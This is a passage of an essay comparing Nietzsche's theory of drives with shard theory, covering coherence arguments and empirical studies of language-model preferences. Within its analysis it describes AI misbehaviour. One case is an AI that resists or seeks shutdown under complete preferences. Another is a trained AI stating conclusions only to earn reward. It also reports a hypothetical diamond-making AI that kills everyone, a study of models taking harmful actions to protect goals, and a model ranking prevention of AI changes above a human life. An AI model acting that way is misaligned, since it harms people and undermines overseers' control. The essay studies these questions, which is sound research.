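A session with a heavier barbell offers 6 units of resistance, all in lifting, and a game against a stronger opponent offers 8, all in chess.

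| Plan | Lifting drive | Chess drive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier barbell | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Stronger opponent | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The lifting drive favours going to the gym, and the chess drive favours playing chess. One formula describes both drives, but they have different aims, just as two parents who each want the best for their own child want different things.

The last column shows what a single objective would require. John would need a common unit for the resistance of a barbell and the resistance of an opponent, and he would have to be motivated by the total. Reginster's reading includes neither requirement. If power itself were John's aim, he would choose chess tonight, and he would give up both activities without regret if local politics offered him more resistance. Some people may be like this, but a person who still misses the gym after giving it up has a drive toward lifting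 that success elsewhere does not satisfy.

It is also doubtful that every drive seeks resistance. Someone with a drive to eat does not usually want food to be harder to get, and the drive toward rest that Nietzsche mentions in *Daybreak* looks like a counterexample by definition. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls a related claim by Katsafanas, that all human action aims at overcoming resistance, "rather incredible". If some drives don't seek resistance, drives have even less in common, and the case for a single objective is weaker.

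Where drives seek resistance, this can help to preserve a plurality of drives, because a drive that destroyed all its rivals would remove some of the resistance its own activity depends on. In *Twilight of the Idols*, Nietzsche writes that a political party needs its enemies, and that a person needs inner enemies too. He thinks people are fruitful only if they have inner opposition.

### Common, rare and sick

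Nietzsche treats a plurality of drives as common but usually poorly ordered. The average person of section 200 has several strong drives, none of which rules for long, and the conflict among them exhausts him. Nietzsche gives no reason to think that such a person will acquire a stable order just by getting older.

Nietzsche considers ordered plurality rare, and his examples are people like Goethe, Caesar and Leonardo. He seems to value it mainly for what it makes possible. Katsafanas argues that Nietzsche regards the unity of drives as a means rather than an end, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this plausible, though it disagrees with much of Katsafanas's book. When one drive enlists the others, as in *Ecce Homo*, the result is also close to having one ruling motive, except that the subordinate abilities stay opposed to one another and keep their own character. John's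 hunger, for example, would lose its character if he ate only to lift.

Nietzsche considers the rule of one drive sick when the others have to be fought down, as in Socrates, or have withered away, as in the man who is nearly all ear. People can still find the result impressive. The crowd admired the ear, and Nietzsche thought Socrates fascinated the Athenians because they needed the same cure he did.

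Nietzsche's account leaves almost no room for a single objective that combines the drives. The contract among drives in *The Gay Science* comes closest, since no drive wins and each gets something. But the contract only lets the drives coexist. It doesn't set a fixed rate for trading the satisfaction of one against that of another. In section 129 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche says people usually lack the scales to compare even the consequences of a single choice.

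## Whether shards merge into one objective

Nietzsche's drives can reach a settlement without agreeing on a common scale of value. Some shard theorists think that shards might go further and merge into one objective. In his description of the AXRP interview with Pope, Filan asked whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimise one utility function or act on a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". Pope and Turner's account of how shards form describes something like the mishmash, but it might not last. Shards that can plan might keep their rivals from becoming active, leaving one or a few motives in charge. Or an agent that understands itself might notice that its shards interfere with one another and replace them with a single utility function.

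Whether shards merge affects how researchers describe the risks of AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that researchers typically describe an AI that has learned the wrong goal as having a different utility function from the one people intended. If shards never merge, a trained system may have no utility function to compare with the intended one.

### Avoiding the contexts that activate rivals

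The fifth of Chan's nine theses is that agentic shards will seize power. He calls a shard agentic if it has a specific goal and pursues it strategically in all contexts. A health shard can keep a shopper out of the sweets aisle, and a work shard can steer him away from video games.

The sweets shard then gets no more reinforcement, while the health shard goes on getting it. In a toy model of Chan's, each shard has a score, and the agent is more likely to follow the shard with the higher one. If h is the score of the health shard and s that of the sweets shard, the chance that the agent follows the sweets shard is

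P = e^s / (e^h + e^s).

With both scores at 0, this is 50%. If reinforcement raises h to 3 while s stays at 0, it falls to 5%, and when h reaches 6 it is about 0.2%. The sweets shard then has almost no influence, even though its strength hasn't changed.

Turner gives a more serious example in an essay on his website, TurnTrout: a man who is kind to his wife everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this while he is elsewhere, he will stay away from the home and try to get rid of his anger.

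This is a plausible way for one shard to gain influence, but it would rarely leave only one. The man has no reason to avoid places that make him want to play the piano. Two shards that can both plan may also thwart each other. If John's work shard keeps him away from his family and his family shard keeps him away from the office, neither has to fade. He also can't always choose his context, because his mother will serve cake whatever he decides.

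The process also depends on continued learning, so it would stop in a language model with frozen weights. Chan suggests that in an agent that is still learning, regularisation (training techniques that discourage unnecessary complexity) would probably speed up the loss of shards by removing circuits that do little.

If one shard did eliminate all its rivals, the agent would have one ruling motive. In Nietzsche's Socrates, reason had to keep fighting the appetites, but this motive would meet less resistance because its rivals would seldom be active enough to oppose it. Chan isn't sure that agents would develop this way. He expects them to become more coherent over time, but he thinks their shards might merge and reconcile instead of displacing one another.

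### The diamond story

Turner describes such a reconciliation in a story, also on TurnTrout, about an AI that makes diamonds. He sets out in detail how simple training might give an AI a chosen value, and he picked diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. The AI kills everyone, which Turner allows because he only wants to know whether training could instil the value and make it last. He warns that he made up the details and that many of them will be wrong.

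The AI begins as a robot that has learned about the world by prediction and how to move by imitating people. Its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects, so that a shard forms around diamonds rather than shiny things in general. Later they offer it a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, penalising the first choice and rewarding the second. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so this training strengthens the subshards that favour more diamonds overall. Other shards also form during training, for power, reward, games and, weakly, human approval.

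Eventually the AI learns to predict its own behaviour. Turner compares it to a person who wants pretzels only when they are nearby. If this person predicts that he will walk past a bag of pretzels on his way out of the house without stopping, he will be wrong. The AI likewise has to learn which of its shards will activate in which situations, and how further training will change them. It can then take precautions, such as a tripwire that restores an earlier version of itself if it begins to care less about diamonds.

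An AI like this can notice when its shards make it miss out on something it values. Suppose there are diamonds nearby and, for a limited time, it could acquire 100 more from far away. The nearby diamonds activate a subshard for looking at diamonds, so the AI goes to look at them and misses its chance. If it had acquired the distant diamonds first, it could have looked at the nearby ones afterwards. Changing itself to act in that order would be a Pareto improvement, meaning some of its shards would do better and none would do worse. In the story, the AI removes such losses until its shards settle into a stable utility function active in every context. Turner calls this step a "values handshake".

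Turner's AI ends up with one combined objective that includes diamonds acquired, time spent near diamonds or looking at them, power, and games won. Diamonds carry a heavy weight in this objective, and the AI makes a great many of them. Turner stresses that an agent that settles on optimising a single simple quantity, such as diamonds, seems "extremely hard and anti-natural" to get.

The case of the 100 diamonds is easy, though, because the AI can satisfy both subshards by changing the order of its actions. It never has to work out how many diamonds a game is worth. An agent could avoid every loss of this kind and still have no common scale for its values.

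### Fixed weights and shifting weights

A common scale requires fixed weights. Suppose that the value John puts on an outcome o in context c is

U(o, c) = w(c) · S(o) + (1 − w(c)) · E(o),

where S measures strength, E measures enjoyment, and w(c) is the weight he gives to strength in that context. If w is 0.7 everywhere, John has a single utility function. But suppose that w is 0.7 at the gym and 0.3 in the sweet shop.

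John has a voucher for a box of chocolates on Saturday, worth 10 units of enjoyment. For a euro, either the gym or the shop will swap it for a voucher for a training session, worth 10 units of strength, or swap it back. A euro is worth 1 unit to him in either place. At the gym he values the session at 7 and the chocolates at 3, so he pays a euro to swap. In the shop the values are reversed, so he pays another euro to swap back. He now has his original voucher and two euros less, and he may do the same tomorrow. If w, the weight he gives to strength, had stayed at 0.7, he would have paid once and kept the session.

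Shifting weights can also leave a person worse off by both motives, even when no money is involved. At the gym, John will give up 2 units of enjoyment for 1 of strength, because the strength counts for 0.7 and the enjoyment for only 0.6. In the shop, he will give up 2 units of strength for 1 of enjoyment. After both trades, he has lost a unit of each.

With any fixed w between one third and two thirds, John would refuse both trades, so settling on a weight in that range would serve both motives better. But the choice of weight would still matter, because in many of his other choices a weight of 0.65 would favour strength and a weight of 0.35 would favour enjoyment. John can see that he should stop trading in opposite directions and still not know which weight to adopt.

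Turner gave a similar argument when Wei Dai, another writer on LessWrong, asked him whether agents made of shards would eventually maximise a utility function. Turner imagined that he cared about dogs and diamonds. If his dog shard made him daydream about dogs at work, he would do worse overall, and would probably end up with fewer diamonds and less ability to care for dogs. Stopping would serve both shards better. He expects many minds made of shards to settle on utility functions for this reason, although he calls this "a somewhat mild statement". In his view, the agent adopts the function as a standard for making decisions, and its shards would reject any function they could foresee leading to bad results. The agent also wouldn't spend much effort working out what to do in strange situations it never expected to meet.

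Dai asked why the agent wouldn't adopt a complete utility function, which would also cover unforeseen situations and make it easier for the agent to merge with similar agents. He also worried that shards might not be clever enough to choose a good one. Turner's more limited function would stop John from paying for the same voucher twice, but John's old shards might still determine what he did in situations the function didn't cover.

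The argument also assumes that each shard can rank outcomes, which many may be unable to do. In his essay on values, Turner describes a candy shard as perhaps a few thousand rules, one of which makes a person grab any candy at the centre of his vision. He writes that "maximize my candy-value" is a type error, because such a shard need not rank its outputs or give them numbers. A rule for grabbing candy does not track how much enjoyment John lost earlier. A handshake could therefore include only shards that use the planner to compare outcomes across contexts, and would leave out simpler reflexes. This fits the diamond story, in which the AI becomes more coherent about the quantities that matter to its most powerful and reflective subshards.

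### Whether avoiding losses requires a utility function

Many researchers expect capable agents to have utility functions because of coherence arguments, according to which an agent whose behaviour fits no utility function will waste resources, as John does when he pays to swap his voucher back and forth. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth pointed out a gap. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of swaps that leaves it with what it had at the start. But an agent can also have incomplete preferences, which means that it prefers neither of two things to the other and keeps whichever it has.

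Wentworth compared such an agent to a committee whose members must all approve any change. If John's motives for strength and enjoyment each had a veto, he would keep whichever voucher he got first, because one motive would block every swap. He would lose nothing, yet no utility function over vouchers would describe him. Wentworth thought financial markets were like this. They are hard to exploit, but a market as a whole generally has no utility function, because the assets it holds depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders. He suspected that people, too, were closer to committees than to single maximisers.

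Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote up one of their conversations as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, later persuaded him that incomplete preferences do lead to losses. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members of a committee can gain by giving up some of their vetoes. They imagine that they have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

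| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth ranks anchovy below both and Lorell ranks it above both. A simplified version of their example shows what they could gain. On half of their evenings they have mushroom and are offered anchovy instead, and on the other half they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. Wentworth vetoes the first trade and Lorell vetoes the second, so they always keep the pizza they have, which is worth 1.5 on average to Wentworth and 2 to Lorell.

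If both agree in advance to give up these vetoes, they accept every offer, and the averages rise to 2 and 2.5. They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni has replaced every mushroom pizza. If pepperoni were offered twice as often as anchovy, they could keep the amount of anchovy the same by tossing a coin in advance to decide whether Lorell gives up his veto. Without the vetoes, the pair act on a single ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, and will end up with a utility function unless bargaining breaks down.

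This could happen for several reasons. They acknowledge that the two members may have different beliefs about which offers will come, so there may be no lottery that both would accept. They also discuss real markets, which most economists think have no single utility function. They argue that if the economists are right, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts. But nobody has done so, which could mean that such contracts are very hard to arrange, even among people who can talk to one another and hire lawyers.

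Elliott Thornley, who had already criticised coherence arguments in *There are no coherence theorems*, replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. He agreed that an agent can lose out by vetoing every trade that any one of its utility functions ranks as worse than not trading. But he called this rule myopic and pointed out that agents with incomplete preferences can make decisions in other ways.

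John, for example, could look ahead and reject any plan if another available plan would satisfy both of his motives better. He could also refuse any option that satisfies both less well than one he has already turned down. This would require a good memory but no fixed weights on the two motives. At the gym, he might still give up 2 units of enjoyment for 1 of strength. He would then refuse the opposite trade at the shop, because it would leave him with one unit less of each than he started with. If he had visited the shop first, he would have made that trade and refused the one at the gym. The order of his visits would still affect what he got, but he would never end up worse off on both motives.

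A later formal result on the same forum supports Thornley. According to its author, if an agent with incomplete preferences follows a certain rule, no other sequence of actions would predictably make it better off by its own standards, however complex its choices are. A reader suggested that the agent might still commit itself to more complete preferences, as bargaining subagents would. The author replied that an example would have to show that the agent itself, and not the subagents, strictly preferred the commitment. This is hard to judge under shard theory, because an agent made of shards has no standards apart from theirs, and many shards have no complete standards of their own.

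Perfect foresight would reduce the disagreement. If John could plan his whole life in advance, with lotteries among his options, any plan that no other plan beat on both strength and enjoyment would maximise some weighted sum of the two. An observer could then find a fixed weight that fitted his plan. But many weights would avoid losses equally well, and the one the observer found might reflect only which plan John happened to choose. Coherence arguments therefore give a better reason to expect something like a utility function in an agent that plans everything at once than in one that makes each choice as it arises.

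The dispute matters for AI safety because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build agents that let people switch them off. An agent with complete preferences may resist being switched off if it finds a longer run even slightly better than a shorter one, or try to get switched off if it finds the shorter run slightly better. An agent with no preference between the two would do neither, even if one run became slightly better. Thornley was still developing this proposal in 2025. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent would have a reason to complete its preferences, which could remove the protection.

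### Whether the strongest shards survive reflection

Even if an agent's shards settle on a utility function, that function may not reflect the shards that used to be strongest. Soares raised this objection to the diamond story. He expects that training an AI to think well would give it many goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Its supposed diamond shard might also lead it to seek glittering things, or closeness to diamonds, rather than diamonds themselves. The AI's values after reflection would depend heavily on how it resolves the conflicts among these goals.

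Soares gives the example of a person who enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger, but it might not survive when the person thinks it over. He also observes that people who could never bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one can still drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, such a person might decide to care more about people he can't see, or less about the ones he can.

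Turner agreed that reflection could be sensitive in this way and that the subject needed more work, such as a mathematical theory of coalitions among values. But he thought there was a straightforward reason to expect the AI to keep valuing diamonds. If it mainly chooses options by how many diamonds they lead to, it will choose a utility function the same way and reject one that leads to few. The enjoyment of mockery might disappear because it directly conflicts with other powerful shards, such as kindness. A shard for making staples would not conflict so directly with the diamond shard. Both would need materials, but the AI could use some comets for staples and others for diamonds.

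This is a good reply if the diamond shard is strong and active while the AI is reflecting, but it is less reassuring about shards that are strong only in particular situations. One commenter thought that shards closely connected with planning, such as those for science or power, would have the most influence on reflection. He compared the others to his own urge to eat ice cream, which he plans around without believing that eating it is a fundamental moral good. Another suggested that reflection is a context like any other, so trainers could make the AI reflect and reward it for deciding that it wants more diamonds. This might work, but an AI that understood its training could state that conclusion just to get the reward.

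The same difficulty arises for John. If he chooses how much weight to give each motive when no chocolate or barbells are in sight, a motive that seldom affects what he does, such as a liking for tidy plans, might influence his choice more than either of the motives he is trying to reconcile.

### The missing steps between a shard and a rational agent

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, complained that shard theory does not explain how rational agents emerge from shards. He doesn't consider it a theory or even a hypothesis, because he thinks it mostly restates the common assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics, or rules of thumb. He would rather study how simple heuristics combine into increasingly goal-directed parts, as Marvin Minsky did in *Society of Mind*. In Ngo's view, shard theorists neglected this question because they were so determined to reject the single maximiser.

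His example is how ordinary moral motives, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into a utilitarian outlook, which aims to maximise overall welfare. A woman who comforts her friends and gives money to beggars might come to see both as instances of one principle. She might then follow the principle even when it conflicts with the feelings she started with, for example by sending the money abroad. This differs from Turner's handshake because her motives combine when one principle seems to explain them, whether or not they had been interfering with each other.

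A more sympathetic critic saw the same gap. Shard theory begins with simple rules, such as going to a diamond when one is near, and ends with competing shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. The critic said that researchers had always wondered how a bag of heuristics could become a rational agent, and that shard theory repeats this problem on a smaller scale inside the agent's head.

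Turner replied that he had not ignored the question, citing the diamond story and his exchange with Dai, but he agreed that there was a substantial gap. He said he had more to write about the theory but had burned out before getting past the introductory material. Some people had told him that everyone already knew what he was saying, although they did not seem to understand it, and he felt he was failing to communicate many of his intuitions. Theoretical progress also seemed less important to him before he had confirmed that real networks develop several situational shards at all, so he turned to experiments.

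This explains why the theory is unfinished but does not complete it. The diamond story describes the AI before and after it becomes reflective, and relies on the AI's intelligence to complete the handshake. Until someone describes the steps in between, the handshake is a guess about what a very capable agent would choose to do. It does not follow from how reinforcement forms shards.

### The handshake and the contract among drives

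The handshake resembles the contract among drives in section 333 of *The Gay Science*, since each is an agreement between parts of a mind with no judge above them. Nietzsche's contract is among drives that have just been in conflict, so each has already influenced how the person sees the matter. Turner's handshake, however, is among whichever shards are active at the time, which could leave some out. By that point in the diamond story, the AI has killed everyone, and its weak shard for human approval is active mainly near humans, so that shard would presumably have little effect on the terms.

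Nietzsche does not say what enforces the contract. It may last only as long as each drive is strong enough to defend its share, in which case a drive that grew much stronger could break it. Wentworth and Lorell's contract also needs a way to bind its members, because Lorell will want his veto back when he is faced with an anchovy pizza. Turner's AI can rewrite its own weights, so it can remove the tendencies that would lead it to break the agreement. John can't rewrite his brain. If he decides at the gym that strength will have a weight of 0.6 from now on, he will still have the same shards when he walks into the sweet shop.

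Nietzsche's drives all survive their agreement and may conflict again over the next piece of news, but shards would not survive a complete handshake as shards, because a shard is active only in certain contexts and the new utility function is active in all of them. The subshard for looking at diamonds would become a term in that function for the time spent looking at them, and the sight of a diamond would no longer distract the AI from better opportunities. If John could do the same, he would still eat some chocolate, in the amount set by his weights, but walking into the sweet shop would no longer make him want more.

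## What tests on trained networks show

Turner began testing whether networks develop several situational motives by studying a small network that solves mazes. Researchers have since asked large language models more than a million questions about which outcomes they prefer, and some have concluded that the models' values become more unified as the models grow more capable.

### A network trained to reach cheese

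*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that another team had trained by reinforcement learning. The network received a picture of a maze and chose one move at a time. It got a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Heading for the top right was therefore a good way to find the cheese, and the same rewards could strengthen both a tendency to go to the top right and a tendency to go to the cheese.

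In later tests the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. The network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. To find out what made the difference, the researchers examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the fork to the cheese.

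The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers took the walking distance into account. Cheese behind a wall might be two squares away in a straight line but thirty on foot, and an agent that weighed the cheese against the effort of reaching it would consider only the walking distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, much as the bowl on John's desk activates his sweets motive. But the network may be bad at measuring paths and use the straight-line distance as an estimate, in which case it could be pursuing a single objective clumsily.

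The researchers also looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the picture to a move. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, and in 11 of these grids high numbers marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these 11 grids with ones from a maze where the cheese lay elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese lay in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value was often enough to send the network to the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, which suggests that the network has cheese circuits the researchers had not found.

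The researchers also recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that change while the network was choosing its moves. The network became much less likely to go to the cheese. A similar edit made it more likely to go to the corner, and both edits worked when combined.

These results suggest that this network has several motives, but they do not show that the motives lack a common scale. A network that gave the cheese and the corner fixed values, and reduced each value with distance, would also choose the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. The results are also weak evidence about large models. The maze network has only 3.5 million weights and learned a single task in which its two targets were almost always close together, while language models learn from human writing and from rewards for many tasks. There is also no evidence that the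 maze network represents its own motives, and without doing so it could hardly have tried to reconcile them.

### What would count as evidence

If a researcher asked John a hundred questions at the gym, his answers might perfectly fit a weight of 0.7 on strength, but the researcher would not learn that he uses a weight of 0.3 in the sweet shop. Consistent answers in one context therefore don't rule out many shards, and varied behaviour doesn't rule out a single objective with several terms.

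It would be evidence for shards and against a single learned objective if an agent traded one thing for another at a different rate when researchers changed something that left the outcomes the same, such as the place where they asked. The evidence would be stronger if separate circuits produced the two rates, and if removing one circuit left the other working. It would be stronger still if the agent lost something by its own standards, as John did when he paid twice to swap his voucher.

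If a network has a single objective, the rates should stay the same in unfamiliar contexts. Some internal quantity should also govern its choices, plans and effort together, so that altering this quantity would change all of them. Shard theory gives no reason to expect this unless the shards have already merged. Turner expects them to merge only in an agent that understands itself well, so finding many motives in today's models would not refute him. But his prediction would gain support if models became steadily more unified as they grew more capable.

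### Preferences that fit one scale

The main evidence for such a trend comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They then showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". From the answers, they estimated an average utility μ and a spread σ for each outcome, on the assumption that the probability of choosing x over y is

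P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x is 1 unit better than y and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

The larger the model, the better these utilities predicted its choices. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, cycles made up less than 1% of the sampled triples, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Larger models gave lotteries utilities closer to the average utility of the prizes. The researchers could also estimate a model's utilities from its activations. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

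Of the three outcomes, these results best fit one combined objective. They count against very narrow shards, because a choice between a kayak and a horse could activate different shards from a choice between a horse and a carbon tax, which would tend to produce cycles in the model's preferences. But most people would also rank ending poverty above getting a kayak, and a model that had learned what people usually prefer could reproduce much of this order without wanting anything. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another, and they suggest that shared training data is the reason. They could also read utilities from the models' activations, which shows that the models represent the ranking but not that it guides everything they do.

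One of their results even counts against a fixed utility function. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later, and found that GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to do. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer $1,000 today to $1,200 next month, but prefer $1,200 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve. If he keeps discounting this way, he will change his mind as the year passes, and he might pay to switch each time. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found a less orderly pattern in the Qwen3 family of models, and concluded that they lack the stable preferences over time that people have.

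### The same outcomes in a different setting

To check whether their results depended on wording, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions after long software logs. The utilities hardly changed. By contrast, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a critique of surveys that measure the cultural values of language models, found that the models' preferences varied greatly with question format.

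Forcing a choice may also create a preference where there was none. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about what they preferred, they did so 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. John could truthfully say "depends" if someone asked whether he wanted chocolate, but a model may say it only because it was trained to be cautious.

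In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models faced a group vote in two versions that the paper treats as logically equivalent. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. Perhaps the wording activated different motives, but many models may have missed that the versions were equivalent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' economic choices rarely form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It distinguishes avoiding cycles from ignoring economically irrelevant features of a question. A model could rank outcomes with perfect consistency within each of two settings and still rank them differently from one setting to the other.

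Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested this by changing the task and keeping the outcomes the same. Five models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. Each model made 122,500 choices. The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, where 1 means the same order. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

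The rates at which models traded one outcome for another also shifted. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. John's rate changes by a factor of 5.4 when his weight on strength goes from 0.7 to 0.3, so the typical shift in the models was smaller but still considerable. The 2.47 figure somewhat overstates the shift, because the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates will differ even if nothing has changed. The average difference between two settings was a factor of 1.55.

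This is the best evidence so far for an ordered plurality in language models, because the overall order stays roughly the same while the trade-offs within it vary with the setting. But Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected. A speechwriter may rank policies differently for two clients without changing his own views. Similarly, a model with one ruling motive, to write whatever suits the task, could produce the same results.

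The study also casts some doubt on the claim that more capable models are more unified. The researchers compared each outcome's rank in every pair of settings and found significant differences in 12% of cases for the smallest model, Llama-8B, and in 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the average change in rank was almost the same, at 2.7 places for Llama-8B and 2.6 for Claude. Claude's answers may have varied less at random, which would make real shifts easier to detect. Five models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

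Models can also be inconsistent when they estimate someone else's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments, such as how much a person would pay for a flight or a hotel, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. This is weaker evidence about the models' own motives, but inconsistent estimates could make a single objective look like several.

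### Preferences without effort

If a model's ranking of outcomes is a motive, the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first estimated how each model ranked outcomes, such as lives saved in various countries, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of choices that had not been used to estimate them. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. They told the models that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Other language models compared pairs of texts without being told which prompt had produced each one.

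| Difference between the prompts | Share of comparisons the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to perform well against not urged | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when urged to, but the prospect of a preferred outcome did not reliably improve their writing. This suggests that a consistent ranking of outcomes can be just a pattern in how a model answers a certain kind of question. By shard theory's definition, the ranking could still come from a shard that influences these answers but is inactive while the model writes. The ranking does not look like the product of a drive, since a drive should move its bearer to act when an opportunity arises.

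The models wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, so they did not ignore the prize completely, even if they did not believe in the sponsor or always tried to do what the prompt asked. An aversion to harm seems to have been active during the writing, while the ranking of countries was not. This fits several motives that are active in different contexts better than one objective that governs both choice and effort.

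### Conflicts between values

Some recent studies present models with conflicts between values and examine which value prevails. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about human values, followed by 1,440 questions about dilemmas. One dilemma, about a proposal for mass surveillance, set security against independence. All ten models gave tradition and caring for people close by a higher relative priority in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire, and nine gave power and conformity a lower one.

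Telling a model to argue for one side moved its answers toward that side in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. This proves little about motives, since people can also argue for positions they don't hold. The change in the models' answers between the questionnaire and the dilemmas is more informative, because nobody had told them to take a side. It supports an ordered plurality only weakly, however, because a dilemma also adds facts that could change what someone with fixed values would recommend.

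Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, looked more closely at how a conflict is resolved. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms and asked one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whether it would commit the harm or lose the goal. In separate questions, they measured how important the model considered each goal (G) and how severe it considered each harm (H). They then predicted its preference for the harmful option with a simple sum,

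D = α + β₁ · G − β₂ · H,

where D is a logarithm of the odds, so that 0 means an even chance. The sum explained about 56% of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had not used to fit it. This closely resembles shards whose bids add up, with one bid for protecting the goal and another against the harm. It would fit a single utility function equally well.

The two explanations come apart when the presentation changes. Putting the conflicts into a fictional story shifted the model toward refusal by a roughly constant amount, according to the fitted line

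D(story) = −7.53 + 1.10 · D(short question).

If a conflict had D = 5 in the short question, the model would choose harm 99% of the time. In the story, the same conflict would have D of about −2, and the chance of harm would fall to about 12%. The story adds details, so someone with fixed values might also respond differently to it. But the researchers also kept the story the same and changed only the form of the answer. The model chose harm in 47.8% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to issue a command to a software tool. The harm and the goal were the same in both cases, so a fixed utility function over outcomes does not easily explain the difference. The result favours the view that motives depend on context, although it comes from one model and the researchers did not identify the circuits responsible.

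In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) looked for internal structure. They gave each value, such as honesty or helpfulness, a position in the activations and used the difference between two values' positions to predict which would prevail. The method also worked for pairs whose results they had not used to fit it. Given one conflict that a value won and one that it lost, the method identified which was which 69% to 81% of the time on average in five models, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the activations using these positions shifted the trade-off in the intended direction for all eight pairs they tried in one model.

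This is perhaps the best internal evidence for one combined objective, because separate shards would not need a common scale. But the predictions were far from perfect, and were weaker for conflicts between two protective values. A shared scale could also help a model compare values while still giving them different weights in different contexts.

### Errors on hard tasks

A model with one wrong objective should make errors that serve that objective. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked instead how much of a model's error is random. They repeated the same task many times and divided the average error into two parts,

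error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error, but all of it comes from variance, because its average answer is right.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves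 step by step toward a target. The larger networks learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

These results count against the view that models fail mainly because one wrong motive rules them, but they do not support shards over a single objective. A student who wants only the right answer will still make inconsistent guesses about chemistry he doesn't understand, and a collection of shards might answer the same question the same way every time because the context would be the same. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks for which training had probably not given the models a wrong goal, so the tests were unlikely to reveal one. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

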